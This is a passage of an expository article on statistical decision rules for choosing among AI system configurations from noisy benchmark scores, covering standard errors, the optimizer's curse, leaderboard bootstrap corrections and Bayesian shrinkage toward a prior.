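# Pessimistic decision rules for choosing between AI systems under noisy evaluations

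## What is being chosen, and why are the evaluations uncertain?

Someone using a pessimistic decision rule judges each option by an unfavourable estimate of its value rather than the most likely one. Statisticians and economists have studied such rules since the mid-twentieth century, mainly for problems where data are scarce or where nobody can defend one set of probabilities over another. Both conditions often hold when a developer, buyer or regulator has to choose between AI systems based on test results. The results are noisy, the tests only partly resemble the work the system will do, and some systems may have been tested far more than others.

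### The decision

Training usually leaves a developer with several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved along the way. Each can run under different system prompts and decoding settings, which control how the model generates text. *StepCOPS* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) treats the choice among these configurations as a separate stage of development, and its experiments compared 24 of them. It counts the system prompt, the decoding settings, the code that reads the model's answers and the fallback behaviour as parts of what the team is choosing. A *candidate* is one complete configuration that could go into use, so the same model with two different prompts counts as two candidates. The *incumbent* is the system already in use, which stays if no candidate replaces it. The *chooser* is whoever applies the rule, whether a release team, a buyer, a leaderboard operator or a regulator.

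The chooser has a finite evaluation and can release one candidate. Some releases are easier to reverse than others. In a staged rollout, a few people get access first, so early use serves as a further test, and the chooser can withdraw the candidate if it does badly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company allowed limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks, saw kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed, paused access, and built new evaluations from what it had learned. If the chooser instead publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, so the chooser has only the evaluation done beforehand to decide by.

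### True value, score and standard error

A candidate's *true value* is how well it would do in actual use, which the chooser cannot see. Its *score* is the evaluation's estimate of that value. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) proposes connecting the two by treating the test questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* similarly distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed list of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A chooser cares about generalized accuracy because users will ask questions that aren't in the benchmark.

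The *standard error* is the typical size of the random error in a score. For a test that a candidate either passes or fails task by task, the formula is short. Suppose the candidate passes a randomly drawn task with probability $p$, and count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. One result has variance $p(1-p)$. The variances of independent results add, so the total over $n$ tasks has variance $np(1-p)$. Dividing the total by $n$ to get a pass rate divides the variance by $n^2$, which leaves $p(1-p)/n$. The standard error is the square root:

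$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The chooser doesn't know $p$, so they substitute the observed pass rate. A candidate that passes 80 tasks out of 100 has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 100} = 0.04$, or 4 percentage points. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks. Tests are often small when each task is long and costly to build. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, a benchmark of command-line work for AI agents, has 66 tasks, so a candidate that passed 80% of them at one attempt each would have a standard error of almost 5 points.

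A 95% *confidence interval* runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it, which for 80 passes out of 100 is 72.2 to 87.8. If an evaluator repeatedly drew fresh tasks and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true pass rate. This does not mean that any particular interval has a 95% probability of containing it, although people often read it that way. On small tests, the share of intervals that contain the true rate can fall below 95%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated evaluations with known pass rates and found that nominal 95% intervals on 100 tasks contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. A candidate that passes 20 tasks out of 20 gets a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that its true pass rate is known exactly.

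To calculate the probability that the true value lies in some range, we need a *prior*, a probability distribution for the true value chosen before seeing the score. The simplest prior that Bowyer and colleagues use treats every pass rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. With this prior, the candidate with 20 passes out of 20 has an expected pass rate of 21/22, about 95%, with an interval of sensible width around it. A chooser with records of earlier models could probably choose a better prior, since a new version of a good model is more likely to pass 85% of tasks than 5%.

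*Regret* is the value lost by not choosing the best candidate. If the released candidate's true value is 79 and the best candidate's is 83, the regret is 4 points. Even a careful chooser can miss the best candidate, and a reckless one can pick it by luck. The chooser usually never learns how large the regret was, because the rejected candidates are never used.

### Errors that more tasks reduce

The standard error includes two kinds of noise, which Wang (2025) separates in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Data noise comes from which questions happened to be drawn, and prediction noise comes from the model answering the same question differently on different attempts. When a candidate attempts each task once, $p(1-p)/n$ covers both, and both shrink as $n$ grows. Running the same tasks again reduces only the prediction noise. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering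 correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, a second attempt at every question cuts the variance by a third, and further attempts can never cut it by more than two thirds in total.

Prediction noise can amount to several percentage points. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models with two scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and feeds the results back. They ran each combination ten times at each of two temperatures, a setting that controls the randomness in a model's output. Each run covered the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, where an agent has to repair real faults in Python projects. The best and worst of ten identical runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, depending on the configuration. Setting the temperature to zero did not help, and in several configurations the standard deviation between runs was still 1.5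 points or more. Runs tended to diverge within the first few percent of the text, after which the agents pursued different solutions. A gap of 2 or 3 points between single runs of two candidates could therefore also appear between two runs of the same candidate.

The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent, and even a large test can violate this assumption badly. GSM-Symbolic is a set of school mathematics problems generated by varying fixed templates. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found that scores on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points, against 9.2 points for 100 problems from ten templates. Survey statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of problems per source and $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same source. With ten problems per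 template and Qiu's estimate of 0.74 for $\rho$, the factor is about 7.7, so the 100 problems are about as precise as 13 independent ones. (The measured variance grew by even more, because the 100-template test included so much of the template pool that its variance was unusually small.) Tasks from the same software project resemble each other much less than problems from the same template do. On SWE-bench Verified, 40 tasks drawn at random gave a standard deviation of 7.1 points, and 40 tasks from just two projects gave 9.0.

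### Errors that remain

Making a test longer does not correct for bias in the grader, which in many evaluations is a second language model. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judge models rate 141 responses from a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average rating, and their disagreements over particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Using more judges would reduce that error, but rating more responses would leave most of it in place. In Messing's safety and political-ideology applications, standard errors that ignored choices such as which judge to use were 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. Adding tasks can even make the result more misleading, because the confidence interval narrows around a score that is still biased.

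How much an evaluation error matters for the choice depends on whether it affects all candidates equally. A judge who is equally lenient to everyone raises every score without changing the order, but one who likes a particular candidate's style can change the order by raising only that candidate's score.

Prompts and scaffolds cause error when the test used one setup and the users will have another. If a candidate goes into use with the prompt and scaffold it had in the test, their effect is part of its true value. The size of the effect varies. On a multiple-choice test with an answer key, Messing found average accuracy between 83.9% and 85.3% across four prompt variants. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three coding scaffolds and compared switching scaffolds with rerunning the same one. On a set of 45 hard tasks, switching scaffolds typically changed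 the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning. On the larger task set, they could bound eight of twelve differences between scaffolds within 5 points. But the scaffold OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led a rival by 14 points with another, so a buyer can't apply a correction measured on one model to another.

Evaluations are also uncertain when the test setup is faulty, and the remedy is to fix it. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's maintainers raised the time limit to eight hours on every task and fixed 19 tasks, some of which had unreliable grading.

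Test scores may also fail to match how well a system works in real use. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) reports that systems with strong benchmark results often disappoint in practice, and attributes this partly to metrics that nobody has checked against outcomes in deployment. Shihab and colleagues prove a bound on regret in which this mismatch between score and use, called the *proxy gap*, is a separate term that stays the same size however much test data the chooser collects.

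### Risk and ambiguity

Decision theorists call uncertainty with known probabilities *risk*, and uncertainty for which no single probability distribution is justified *ambiguity*. A bet on drawing red from an urn of 50 red and 50 black balls involves risk. If the urn holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, the bet involves ambiguity. The error from sampling tasks is close to pure risk, since the formula gives its size. The proxy gap is mostly ambiguity, because test results alone don't show how tests differ from actual use. Uncertainty about graders falls somewhere between, because a chooser who has tried five graders knows something about how much a sixth might differ from them.

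### Three candidates

One example can illustrate all the rules. A chooser will permanently release one of three candidates, A, B and C. Each has a score out of 100, the average of its results on three equally weighted test suites.

| Candidate | Tasks | Score | Standard error | Suite 1 | Suite 2 | Suite 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | about 6,600 | 79 | 0.5 | 80 | 79 | 78 |
| B | about 385 | 81 | 2 | 88 | 83 | 72 |
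| C | 100 | 80 | 4 | 90 | 82 | 68 |

The standard errors come from applying the formula above to the overall pass rate, and the example takes them as given. Calculating them suite by suite would barely change them. If C's tasks were split evenly across the suites, its standard error would be 3.9 points. The suite results are less certain than the averages because each is based on fewer tasks. With an even split, C's 68 would come from about 33 tasks and have a standard error of 8 points.

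B has the highest score, but it leads A by only 2 points, and the standard error of that difference is $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.1$ if the two errors are independent. A has the lowest score, but it has been tested far more than B or C, and its results are nearly the same on every suite. C has both the highest and the lowest individual results in the table.

Seven rules compete for this decision:

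- Under the highest-score rule, the chooser takes the candidate with the best raw score, even though the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high (the optimizer's curse).
- Under the Bayesian expected-value rule, the chooser combines each score with one prior and takes the candidate with the highest expected true value.
- Under the upper-bound rule (UCB), the chooser takes the candidate with the highest upper confidence bound, which favours uncertain candidates.
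- Under the lower-bound rule (LCB), the chooser takes the candidate with the highest lower confidence bound, which counts against uncertain candidates.
- Under the maximin rule, the chooser finds each candidate's worst result over a list of scenarios, such as the three suites, and takes the candidate whose worst result is best.
- Under minimax regret, the chooser takes the candidate whose largest possible regret is smallest.
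- Under Gamma-maximin, a robust Bayesian rule, the chooser replaces the one prior with a set of priors and takes the candidate whose lowest expected value over the set is highest.

The rules disagree about this table, and each of the three candidates comes first under at least one of them.

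## Why does the best-scoring candidate usually do worse than its score?

Candidate B has the highest score in the table, 81 out of 100. A chooser who releases B for that reason should expect it to do worse than 81 in use, even if the tests are a fair sample of the work. A candidate usually comes top partly because it is good and partly because it was lucky in the tasks it drew, and the luck doesn't carry over into use. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in a 2006 article in *Management Science*. Economists already knew of a similar effect in auctions, the *winner's curse*, in which the company that wins an oil lease tends to be the one that overestimated the oil most.

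### Where the bias comes from

Call a candidate's true value $v$ and its score $s$. Assume that every score is unbiased, so that over many possible draws of tasks it would average out at the true value. Let $w$ be the candidate with the highest score and $b$ the candidate with the highest true value, which may or may not be the same one. Then

$$s_w - v_w = (s_b - v_b) + (s_w - s_b) + (v_b - v_w)$$

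The left side is the *overstatement*, the amount by which the winner's score exceeds its true value. On the right, $s_b - v_b$ is the error in the best candidate's score. It averages zero because which candidate is best doesn't depend on the random errors in the test. The winner's lead, $s_w - s_b$, cannot be negative because $w$ has the highest score, and the regret, $v_b - v_w$, cannot be negative because $b$ has the highest true value. So the average overstatement is at least zero, and it is above zero whenever some other candidate has a chance of outscoring the best one. Ben-Haim (2019) proves the same result with a pair of inequalities in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The equation also shows that the average regret can't be larger than the average overstatement.

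The bias appears only because the chooser used the scores to decide which score to quote. Each score is unbiased on its own. If the chooser had picked B before the tests, 81 would be a fair estimate of B.

### How large it gets

In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, three candidates have the same true value, and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard error. The winner's score is then too high by 0.85 standard errors on average, which we can check by hand. The range of three scores (the highest minus the lowest) is half the sum of the three pairwise distances. Two independent scores differ by $2/\sqrt{\pi} \approx 1.13$ standard errors on average, so the range averages $1.5 \times 1.13 \approx 1.69$. By symmetry, the top score is on average half of that above the true value, which gives 0.85. If the standard error is 2 points and all three candidates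 have a true value of 80, the winner will score about 81.7 on average. The winner's score is too low only if all three errors are negative, so it is too high seven times out of eight.

More candidates mean more chances for a large lucky error, although each extra one adds less than the last:

| Equally good candidates | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 16 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected overstatement, in standard errors | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 1.54 | 1.77 | 1.95 |

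Estimating the overstatement requires the total number of candidates scored, including variants that a developer tested privately and never published. Shihab and colleagues chose among 24 configurations in their experiments. If that many configurations were really equally good, the best score could overstate the winner's performance by almost two standard errors.

The curse is smaller when candidates share errors. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options whose estimates are each either too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the chooser picks it. If the errors always agree, the chosen estimate is too high only half the time and is right on average. Candidates that attempt the same tasks share part of their error, because an easy set of tasks raises all their scores. If every pair of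 errors has correlation $\rho$, the figures in the table are multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so a correlation of 0.5 reduces 0.85 to 0.60. Sharing a test set doesn't remove the bias completely. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) treats models scored on one validation set and proves that the winner's expected excess is a sum of premiums, one for each observation, and that this sum is never negative.

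The pairwise calculation still works when the standard errors differ, as they do for A, B and C (0.5, 2 and 4 points). If all three had the same true value, the winner's score would be too high by 2.1 points on average. C would come top 42% of the time, B 32% and A 25%, purely because C's score is the noisiest.

Equal true values are the worst case for overstatement. The 2006 article also covered three options with evenly spaced true values, but a simulation error made those figures wrong. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction replaced them, although Ben-Haim's notes still reproduce the old ones. For options one standard error apart, the article gave an expected overstatement of 0.22 standard errors, and the correct figure is 0.54. The table below uses the corrected values. Its last column multiplies the gap between neighboring true values by the chance of a wrong choice. This gives a minimum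 for the expected regret, because a wrong choice loses at least one gap.

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Expected overstatement | Chance of choosing the best | Expected regret, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 66% | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 73% | 0.27 |
| 1.4 | 0.39 | 83% | 0.24 |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 92% | 0.16 |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 98% | 0.06 |

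(All amounts are in standard errors.)

### An inflated forecast and a wrong choice

Noisy scores can inflate the forecast of how well the chosen candidate will perform, and they can lead to the wrong choice. The forecast is most inflated when the candidates are equally good, but then no choice is wrong. Regret, the performance lost by not choosing the best candidate, is largest when neighbouring candidates differ in quality by roughly one standard error, because mistakes are then both likely and large enough to matter.

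The overestimate in the winner's score is often a bigger problem than the risk of choosing the wrong candidate. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, simulated two models that pass 50.0% and 50.5% of tasks and compete on 500 tasks. The worse model won 43% of the time. Choosing it loses only half a point, so the average loss was about 0.2 points, while the winning score was too high by 1.2 points. A buyer who used that score to decide whether a new system was worth the cost of switching would be misled far more by the overestimate than by the choice of model.

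*The optimizer's curse*, a 2026 post on the blog Statistical Modeling, also locates the curse in the forecast, since a naive estimate of what a decision will deliver is too high even if the decision is a good one. This is right when all the scores are equally reliable. Suppose that the three candidates had the same standard error and that, before testing, the chooser expected each of them to be worth about 76. Shrinkage pulls each score towards 76 by the same fraction. If the fraction is one half, scores of 81, 80 and 79 become 78.5, 78 and 77.5. The winner's forecast falls by 2.5 points, but the order stays the same. No fraction could change the order, because every score moves by the same proportion towards the same point. So in this case the highest-score rule makes the same choice as the Bayesian expected-value rule, and the chooser only has to stop using the raw score as the forecast.

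When standard errors are unequal, the highest-score rule can systematically favor noisier candidates over better ones. titotal's *The best cause will disappoint you* describes a charity evaluator comparing interventions, where a more uncertain intervention can outscore a better one. The same can happen to A. Suppose A has a true value of 80 and a standard error of 0.5, and competes with ten candidates that each have a true value of 78 and a standard error of 4. The best score among the ten will be about 84 on average. A comes top only about 3% of the time, and otherwise the chooser loses 2 points of true value. The highest-score rule ignores standard errors, so it doesn't discount the ten noisier scores.

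### How much luck is in a leaderboard?

Xu and colleagues estimate the overstatement on public leaderboards, where nobody knows the true values, by *bootstrapping*. They treat the benchmark's tasks as the whole population and repeatedly draw random samples from them. For SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, each resample contains 268 tasks drawn with replacement. Each drawn task includes every model's result on it, which preserves any luck the models share. They then find the top-scoring model on the resample and record how far its score there exceeds its score on the full benchmark. The average excess over 5,000 resamples estimates how much luck inflates the top score. Because smaller tests are noisier, they multiply this average by $\sqrt{268/500} \approx 0.73$ to scale it to the full test.

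The procedure is called an *m-out-of-N bootstrap* because it draws fewer tasks (*m*) than the benchmark has (*N*). An ordinary bootstrap would draw *N* tasks, here 500. But if two models are really tied, one will still be slightly ahead on the benchmark by accident, and this lead tends to persist in full-size resamples. The procedure would then mistake it for a real lead and underestimate the role of luck. In smaller resamples, the noise outweighs the accidental lead, so the tied models swap places.

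On the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard of February 2026, two of the 173 entries tied for first place with 79.2%. The bootstrap lowered both scores by 0.9 points, to 78.3%. The standard error of one such score is about 1.8 points, so if all 173 entries were equally good and had independent errors, the top score would be too high by nearly 5 points on average. The bootstrap's estimate is much smaller mainly because most entries are too weak to compete for first place, and also because all entries attempt the same tasks, so their errors are not independent.

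The order at the top was less certain than the score. The joint leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of resamples, and the third entry in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues also group entries whose plausible ranks overlap into tiers. The leading tier had 13 members when the intervals covered 80% of resampled ranks and 29 when they covered 99%. Allowing all tasks from the same software project to move together shrank the tier from 13 to 4 but hardly changed the adjustment to the top score.

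Across 14 benchmarks from five families, the adjustment for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The smallest was on WildBench, which has 988 tasks, and the largest was on the instruction-following part of LiveBench, which has 50. Seven adjustments were above one point, and in 12 of the 14 benchmarks the leading tier contained more than one model. Under the paper's approximation, SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to reduce the expected overstatement to half a point.

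During 2025 the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, by a median of 0.8 points. Seven of those rises were smaller than the 0.9-point overstatement for the leaders of February 2026. This doesn't show that the seven records were luck, because the overstatement may have been different in 2025, and the record each new system beat was probably inflated too, which cancels part of the inflation in the difference. Still, a new record by half a point is poor evidence that the new system is better than the old one.

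These adjustments account only for chance in which tasks were sampled. Xu and colleagues treat the models' recorded answers and the judges' ratings as fixed, so noise between runs and bias in the grader are additional sources of error.

### When the search uses the test

A leaderboard at least ranks systems that existed before the test, but developers also use test questions to search for better prompts, keeping the ones that score well and producing new variants of them. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, call this adaptive benchmarking and ask what a developer should report at the end of it. The developer could report the winning prompt's score, or how well a prompt found by this kind of search would do on new questions on average, which measures the whole procedure.

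Their method, SIREN, estimates how well the procedure performs. After the search has produced a shortlist of prompts, SIREN takes questions that the search didn't use and splits them in half ten times. Each time, it uses one half to set each prompt's weight and the other to measure how well the weighted mixture performs. It reports the average over the ten splits, with a confidence interval from a bootstrap over questions.

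Zhang and colleagues tested this with eleven open-weight models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. They used two search methods with four budgets each, for a total of 176 combinations of model, subject, method and budget. The highest score on the shortlist, which is what people usually report, exceeded the reference value by 3.1 points for random search on mathematics. The smallest gap was 1.0 point, for a more sophisticated search on law. The highest score also matched the reference in only 109 of the 176 cases on whether tuning had beaten the default prompt, compared with 167 for SIREN.

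These gaps, though, come mostly from the choice of reference rather than from luck. The reference is the performance of SIREN's own weighted mixture, and the weights in these experiments were nearly equal. A prompt with 40% accuracy and one with 30% would get weights of about 52% and 48%. A developer who deploys the better prompt will do better than a mixture of both, but the comparison counts that difference as an error in the developer's report. Zhang and colleagues also used fresh questions to check each method against its own target. The average error was 0.22 points for the winner's score and 0.24 for SIREN, and both were right about tuning in 165 of 176 cases.

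So these experiments give only weak evidence that picking the best of a shortlist using questions the search did not use inflates scores by much. The inflation should be worse when a developer reports results on the same questions that guided the search, and in the paper's controlled simulations it grew with the number of prompts tried. The distinction between the two targets is still useful, because a team about to release one particular prompt needs to know how that prompt will do, while a team that plans to rerun the search for every new model needs to know how well the search procedure does.

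### When a held-out set does not help

The standard advice for avoiding the winner's curse is to choose a candidate on one set of data and measure it on another. If the errors are random, the winner's luck on the first set doesn't carry over to the second. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) studies cases where this fails because the errors aren't random.

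Bastani and colleagues looked at 55 papers from *Management Science* that estimate a model from data, use it to find a better policy, and report how much better the policy is. In 53 of them, the reported gain came from a model's predictions of what would have happened under the new policy, and 35 of those used the same model to find the policy and to evaluate it. Some of the other 18 fitted a second model to separate data, but Bastani and colleagues prove that this can leave the bias fully intact.

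In one of their examples, an analyst has to choose a single number, say a dose between 0 and 1. The true benefit rises steadily to 100 at a dose of 0.99 and then drops to zero at a dose of 1. The analyst fits a straight line through the origin, which has a slope of 99.5 and fits well almost everywhere, with a typical error of about 6. The line's highest prediction is 99.5, at a dose of 1, where the true benefit is zero. Choosing the dose with the highest prediction therefore selects the one place where the line is badly wrong. A second line fitted to fresh data will appear to confirm the prediction, because it will have the same slope and therefore the same error.

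Bastani and colleagues' larger test simulates refugee resettlement, where agencies assign people to one of 43 locations and hope to raise employment. Published work had reported gains of 22 to 75% from assigning people by a predictive model. The simulation used artificial data in which no assignment could do better than a random one, yet the same evaluation method still produced estimated gains of around 60%. The method would therefore have produced gains of that size whether or not they were real, though this doesn't prove that the published gains were false.

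A chooser who runs every candidate on real tasks and averages the results can use a held-out set to correct the winner's inflated score. Bastani and colleagues note that this works because plain averages give unbiased estimates when the number of options is finite. A held-out set doesn't remove a consistent bias in the scoring method. If a judge model gives long answers higher scores, a search over prompts will find the one that produces the longest answers, and the same judge will overrate that prompt on fresh questions. A second judge from the same model family may well do so too. Fresh questions correct for lucky scores, but the chooser needs a different kind of grader to detect the judge's bias.

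### Comparing the remedies

When the errors are random, the simplest remedy is to pick B on the existing scores, run it on new tasks, and report only the new result. Only the winner needs a second test, and another 385 tasks would give an unbiased estimate of B with a standard error of 2 points. Averaging the two results would bring back some of the bias, because the old score still contains the luck that made B win. The new result is also biased if the chooser retests several finalists and again picks the best.

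If nobody can collect new tasks, the chooser can split the existing ones or use a bootstrap. Xu and colleagues compared such corrections on 100 simulated leaderboards modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where they knew the true values:

| Correction to the winner's score | Average error left, in points | Typical size of error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| m-out-of-N bootstrap | 0.21 | 1.55 |
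| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| Average over 200 random half-splits | 0.06 | 1.64 |
| Shrinkage with a prior fitted to all models | 1.10 | 1.75 |

Splitting removes almost all of the bias, but its correction varies more between leaderboards, so its typical error is slightly larger than with the m-out-of-N bootstrap. The typical errors are all similar because even a perfect correction for selection leaves the ordinary noise in the score. Shrinkage did badly in this comparison, probably because the prior came from all 173 models, including weak ones, and so barely adjusted the scores of the few near the top.

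The bootstrap overcorrects when one candidate is clearly ahead. With two models 10 points apart on 500 tasks, the true overstatement was less than 0.01 points, but the average correction was 0.18 points. The bootstrap also needs every candidate's result on every task, so it can't be used for A, B and C as they stand, because they attempted different numbers of tasks.

*Inference on winners*, a method that Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey published in 2024, needs only the scores and their standard errors. It calculates the distribution of the winner's score, given that this candidate won. B scored 81 and C scored 80, so B could only have won with a score above 80. If B's true value were 81, 72% of its winning scores would be above 81, which suggests that 81 is too high an estimate. The corrected estimate is the true value at which half of B's winning scores would be above 81, which is 78.9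 if the errors are normal and independent.

The correction makes the interval much wider. The ordinary 95% interval for B runs from 77.1 to 84.9, and the corrected one runs from 66.0 to 84.6. Its lower end is so low because B won by only one point. A much worse candidate would rarely win, but when it did, its margin would also be small, so B's narrow win doesn't rule out that B is such a candidate. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey offer a hybrid version that performs better for choosers who only need the interval to be valid on average over the possible winners.

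The corrected score of 78.9 is slightly below A's 79, but this is no reason to switch to A, because the method estimates the value of whichever candidate won and was not designed to rank candidates. To decide whether B, which scored 81 on 385 tasks, is better than A, which scored 79 on 6,600, the chooser also needs some idea of how good candidates usually are.

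## What does maximising expected value require once scores are noisy?

A score is one piece of evidence about a candidate's true value, and the usual quality of such candidates is another. A chooser who follows the highest-score rule looks only at the scores and picks B. The Bayesian expected-value rule, which Smith and Winkler proposed as the remedy for the optimizer's curse, uses both kinds of evidence.

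### Combining a score with a prior

Suppose the true values of candidates like these follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. One candidate has true value $v$, and its score $x$ equals $v$ plus a normal error with standard deviation $e$, its standard error. Once the chooser has seen $x$, the logarithm of the probability density of $v$ is, up to a constant,

$$-\frac{(x-v)^2}{2e^2}-\frac{(v-m)^2}{2s^2}$$

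The left-hand term is largest when $v$ equals the score, and the right-hand term when $v$ equals the prior mean. Their sum is quadratic in $v$, so the updated distribution (the *posterior*) is also normal, and its mean lies where the sum peaks. Setting the derivative to zero gives $(x-v)/e^2=(v-m)/s^2$. Solving for $v$ gives the posterior mean:

$$\hat v=\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}\,x+\frac{e^2}{s^2+e^2}\,m$$

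The scores of many such candidates would have variance $s^2+e^2$, with $s^2$ coming from real differences and $e^2$ from noise. The weight on the score is therefore the share of this variance that comes from real differences. The rest of the weight goes to the prior mean $m$, which shrinks the estimate toward it. If $s$ and $e$ are equal, the chooser's estimate should be halfway between the score and $m$. The estimate will be close to the score after a very long test and close to $m$ after a very short one.

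The formula doesn't depend heavily on the prior being normal. As Burson and Kessler (2026) note in *Robust Estimation of Prior Parameters in Normal-Normal Empirical Bayes*, its estimate has the smallest mean squared error of any that is linear in the score, for every prior with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$. Among all estimates, including nonlinear ones, it has the smallest worst-case mean squared error over those priors. A chooser who knows more about the prior's shape can do better.

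### Caution without a dislike of uncertainty

With a prior standard deviation of 2 points, the three candidates come out as follows:

| Candidate | Score | Standard error | Weight on score | Expected value, prior mean 78 | Expected value, prior mean 76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 79 | 0.5 | 0.94 | 78.9 | **78.8** |
| B | 81 | 2 | 0.50 | **79.5** | 78.5 |
| C | 80 | 4 | 0.20 | 78.4 | 76.8 |

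Let $m$ be the prior mean, the average for candidates of this kind. A's expected value is $74.35+0.059m$ and B's is $40.5+0.5m$, so B has the higher expected value when $m$ is above about 76.7. For example, the rule chooses B if $m$ is 78 and A if $m$ is 76.

The calculation that selects A contains no penalty for uncertainty, although choosing a better-tested candidate over a higher-scoring one looks cautious. This chooser would accept any gamble with a higher expected value, and takes A because much of B's score is probably luck if most candidates are worth about 76. With a prior mean above 81.7, the same formula selects C, the noisiest of the three, because a score of 80 would then probably be bad luck. Noise pulls the estimate towards the prior mean, whether the score is above or below it. It usually counts against a candidate only because the candidates in contention tend to have above-average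 scores.

The prior's spread matters as well as its mean. If the mean is 76 but the standard deviation is more than 2.3 points, B again has the higher expected value, because a wider prior makes a true value near 81 more plausible. But the choice makes little difference here. With the original prior centred on 76, A has only a 59% chance of being truly better than B, and choosing B would lose 0.3 points in expectation.

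Picking the option with the highest adjusted value doesn't bring the optimizer's curse back if the prior is right. The posterior mean is already the expected true value given the scores, and the chooser picks the winner from those same scores, so the choice adds no information. This answers a commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a post recommending this remedy, who objected that the adjusted values are also estimates, so picking the highest should bring the problem back. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) sets out the condition more exactly. A company needs no extra correction for selection if it tests many different product changes and launches the promising ones, but it does need one if it tests one change repeatedly and keeps only the tests that the change passed. A developer who reruns one model until it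 scores well would need the correction too.

### Replacing an incumbent

Many decisions are about whether a proposed change should replace the incumbent. Let $x$ now be the measured gain over the incumbent and $e$ the noise in that gain. The prior describes the true effects of proposed changes, with mean $\mu$ and spread $s$. The chooser should make the change if its expected effect is positive:

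$$\frac{s^2x+e^2\mu}{s^2+e^2}>0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad x>-\mu\,\frac{e^2}{s^2}$$

If proposed changes are neutral on average, the threshold is zero and the chooser should accept any change that measures better. If they are harmful on average, $\mu$ is negative and the threshold is positive. If they help on average, the chooser should accept a change that measures slightly worse.

Suppose that past changes lowered performance by 2 points on average, with a spread of 3. The table compares this threshold with that of a conventional one-sided significance test at the 5% level, which requires a gain of 1.645 standard errors:

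| Noise in the measured gain, in points | 1.5 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain required under the prior | 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 18 |
| Gain required by a 5% test | 2.5 | 4.9 | 9.9 | 14.8 |

The threshold implied by the prior grows with the square of the noise, while the significance threshold grows only in proportion to the noise. Judged by the prior, the conventional test is therefore too strict when noise is low and too lenient when it is very high.

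Azevedo, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors*, derive the same threshold and note that there is no reason for the 5% significance rule to be optimal. In their example, a firm's ideas reduce revenue by 5% on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A test on 110 business units has a standard error of 2.9 points, so the firm should adopt an idea that measures above 1.6%, whereas the 5% significance rule would require 4.7%. But the threshold had only a small effect on profit. In a test of 890 units, the size a standard calculation recommends, switching to the optimal threshold gained the firm about 0.04% of revenue. When testing was expensive, most of the loss came from testing on too many units.

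Replacing a system also takes work, since users have to adapt and engineers have to migrate. If that work is equivalent to losing $c$ points, the expected effect must exceed $c$, and the threshold becomes $c+(c-\mu)e^2/s^2$. In the table's example with noise of 3 points, setting $c$ to 1 point raises the required gain from 2 points to 4. The threshold rises by more than $c$ because the chooser has to discount the measured gain before comparing it with $c$.

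### Where the prior comes from

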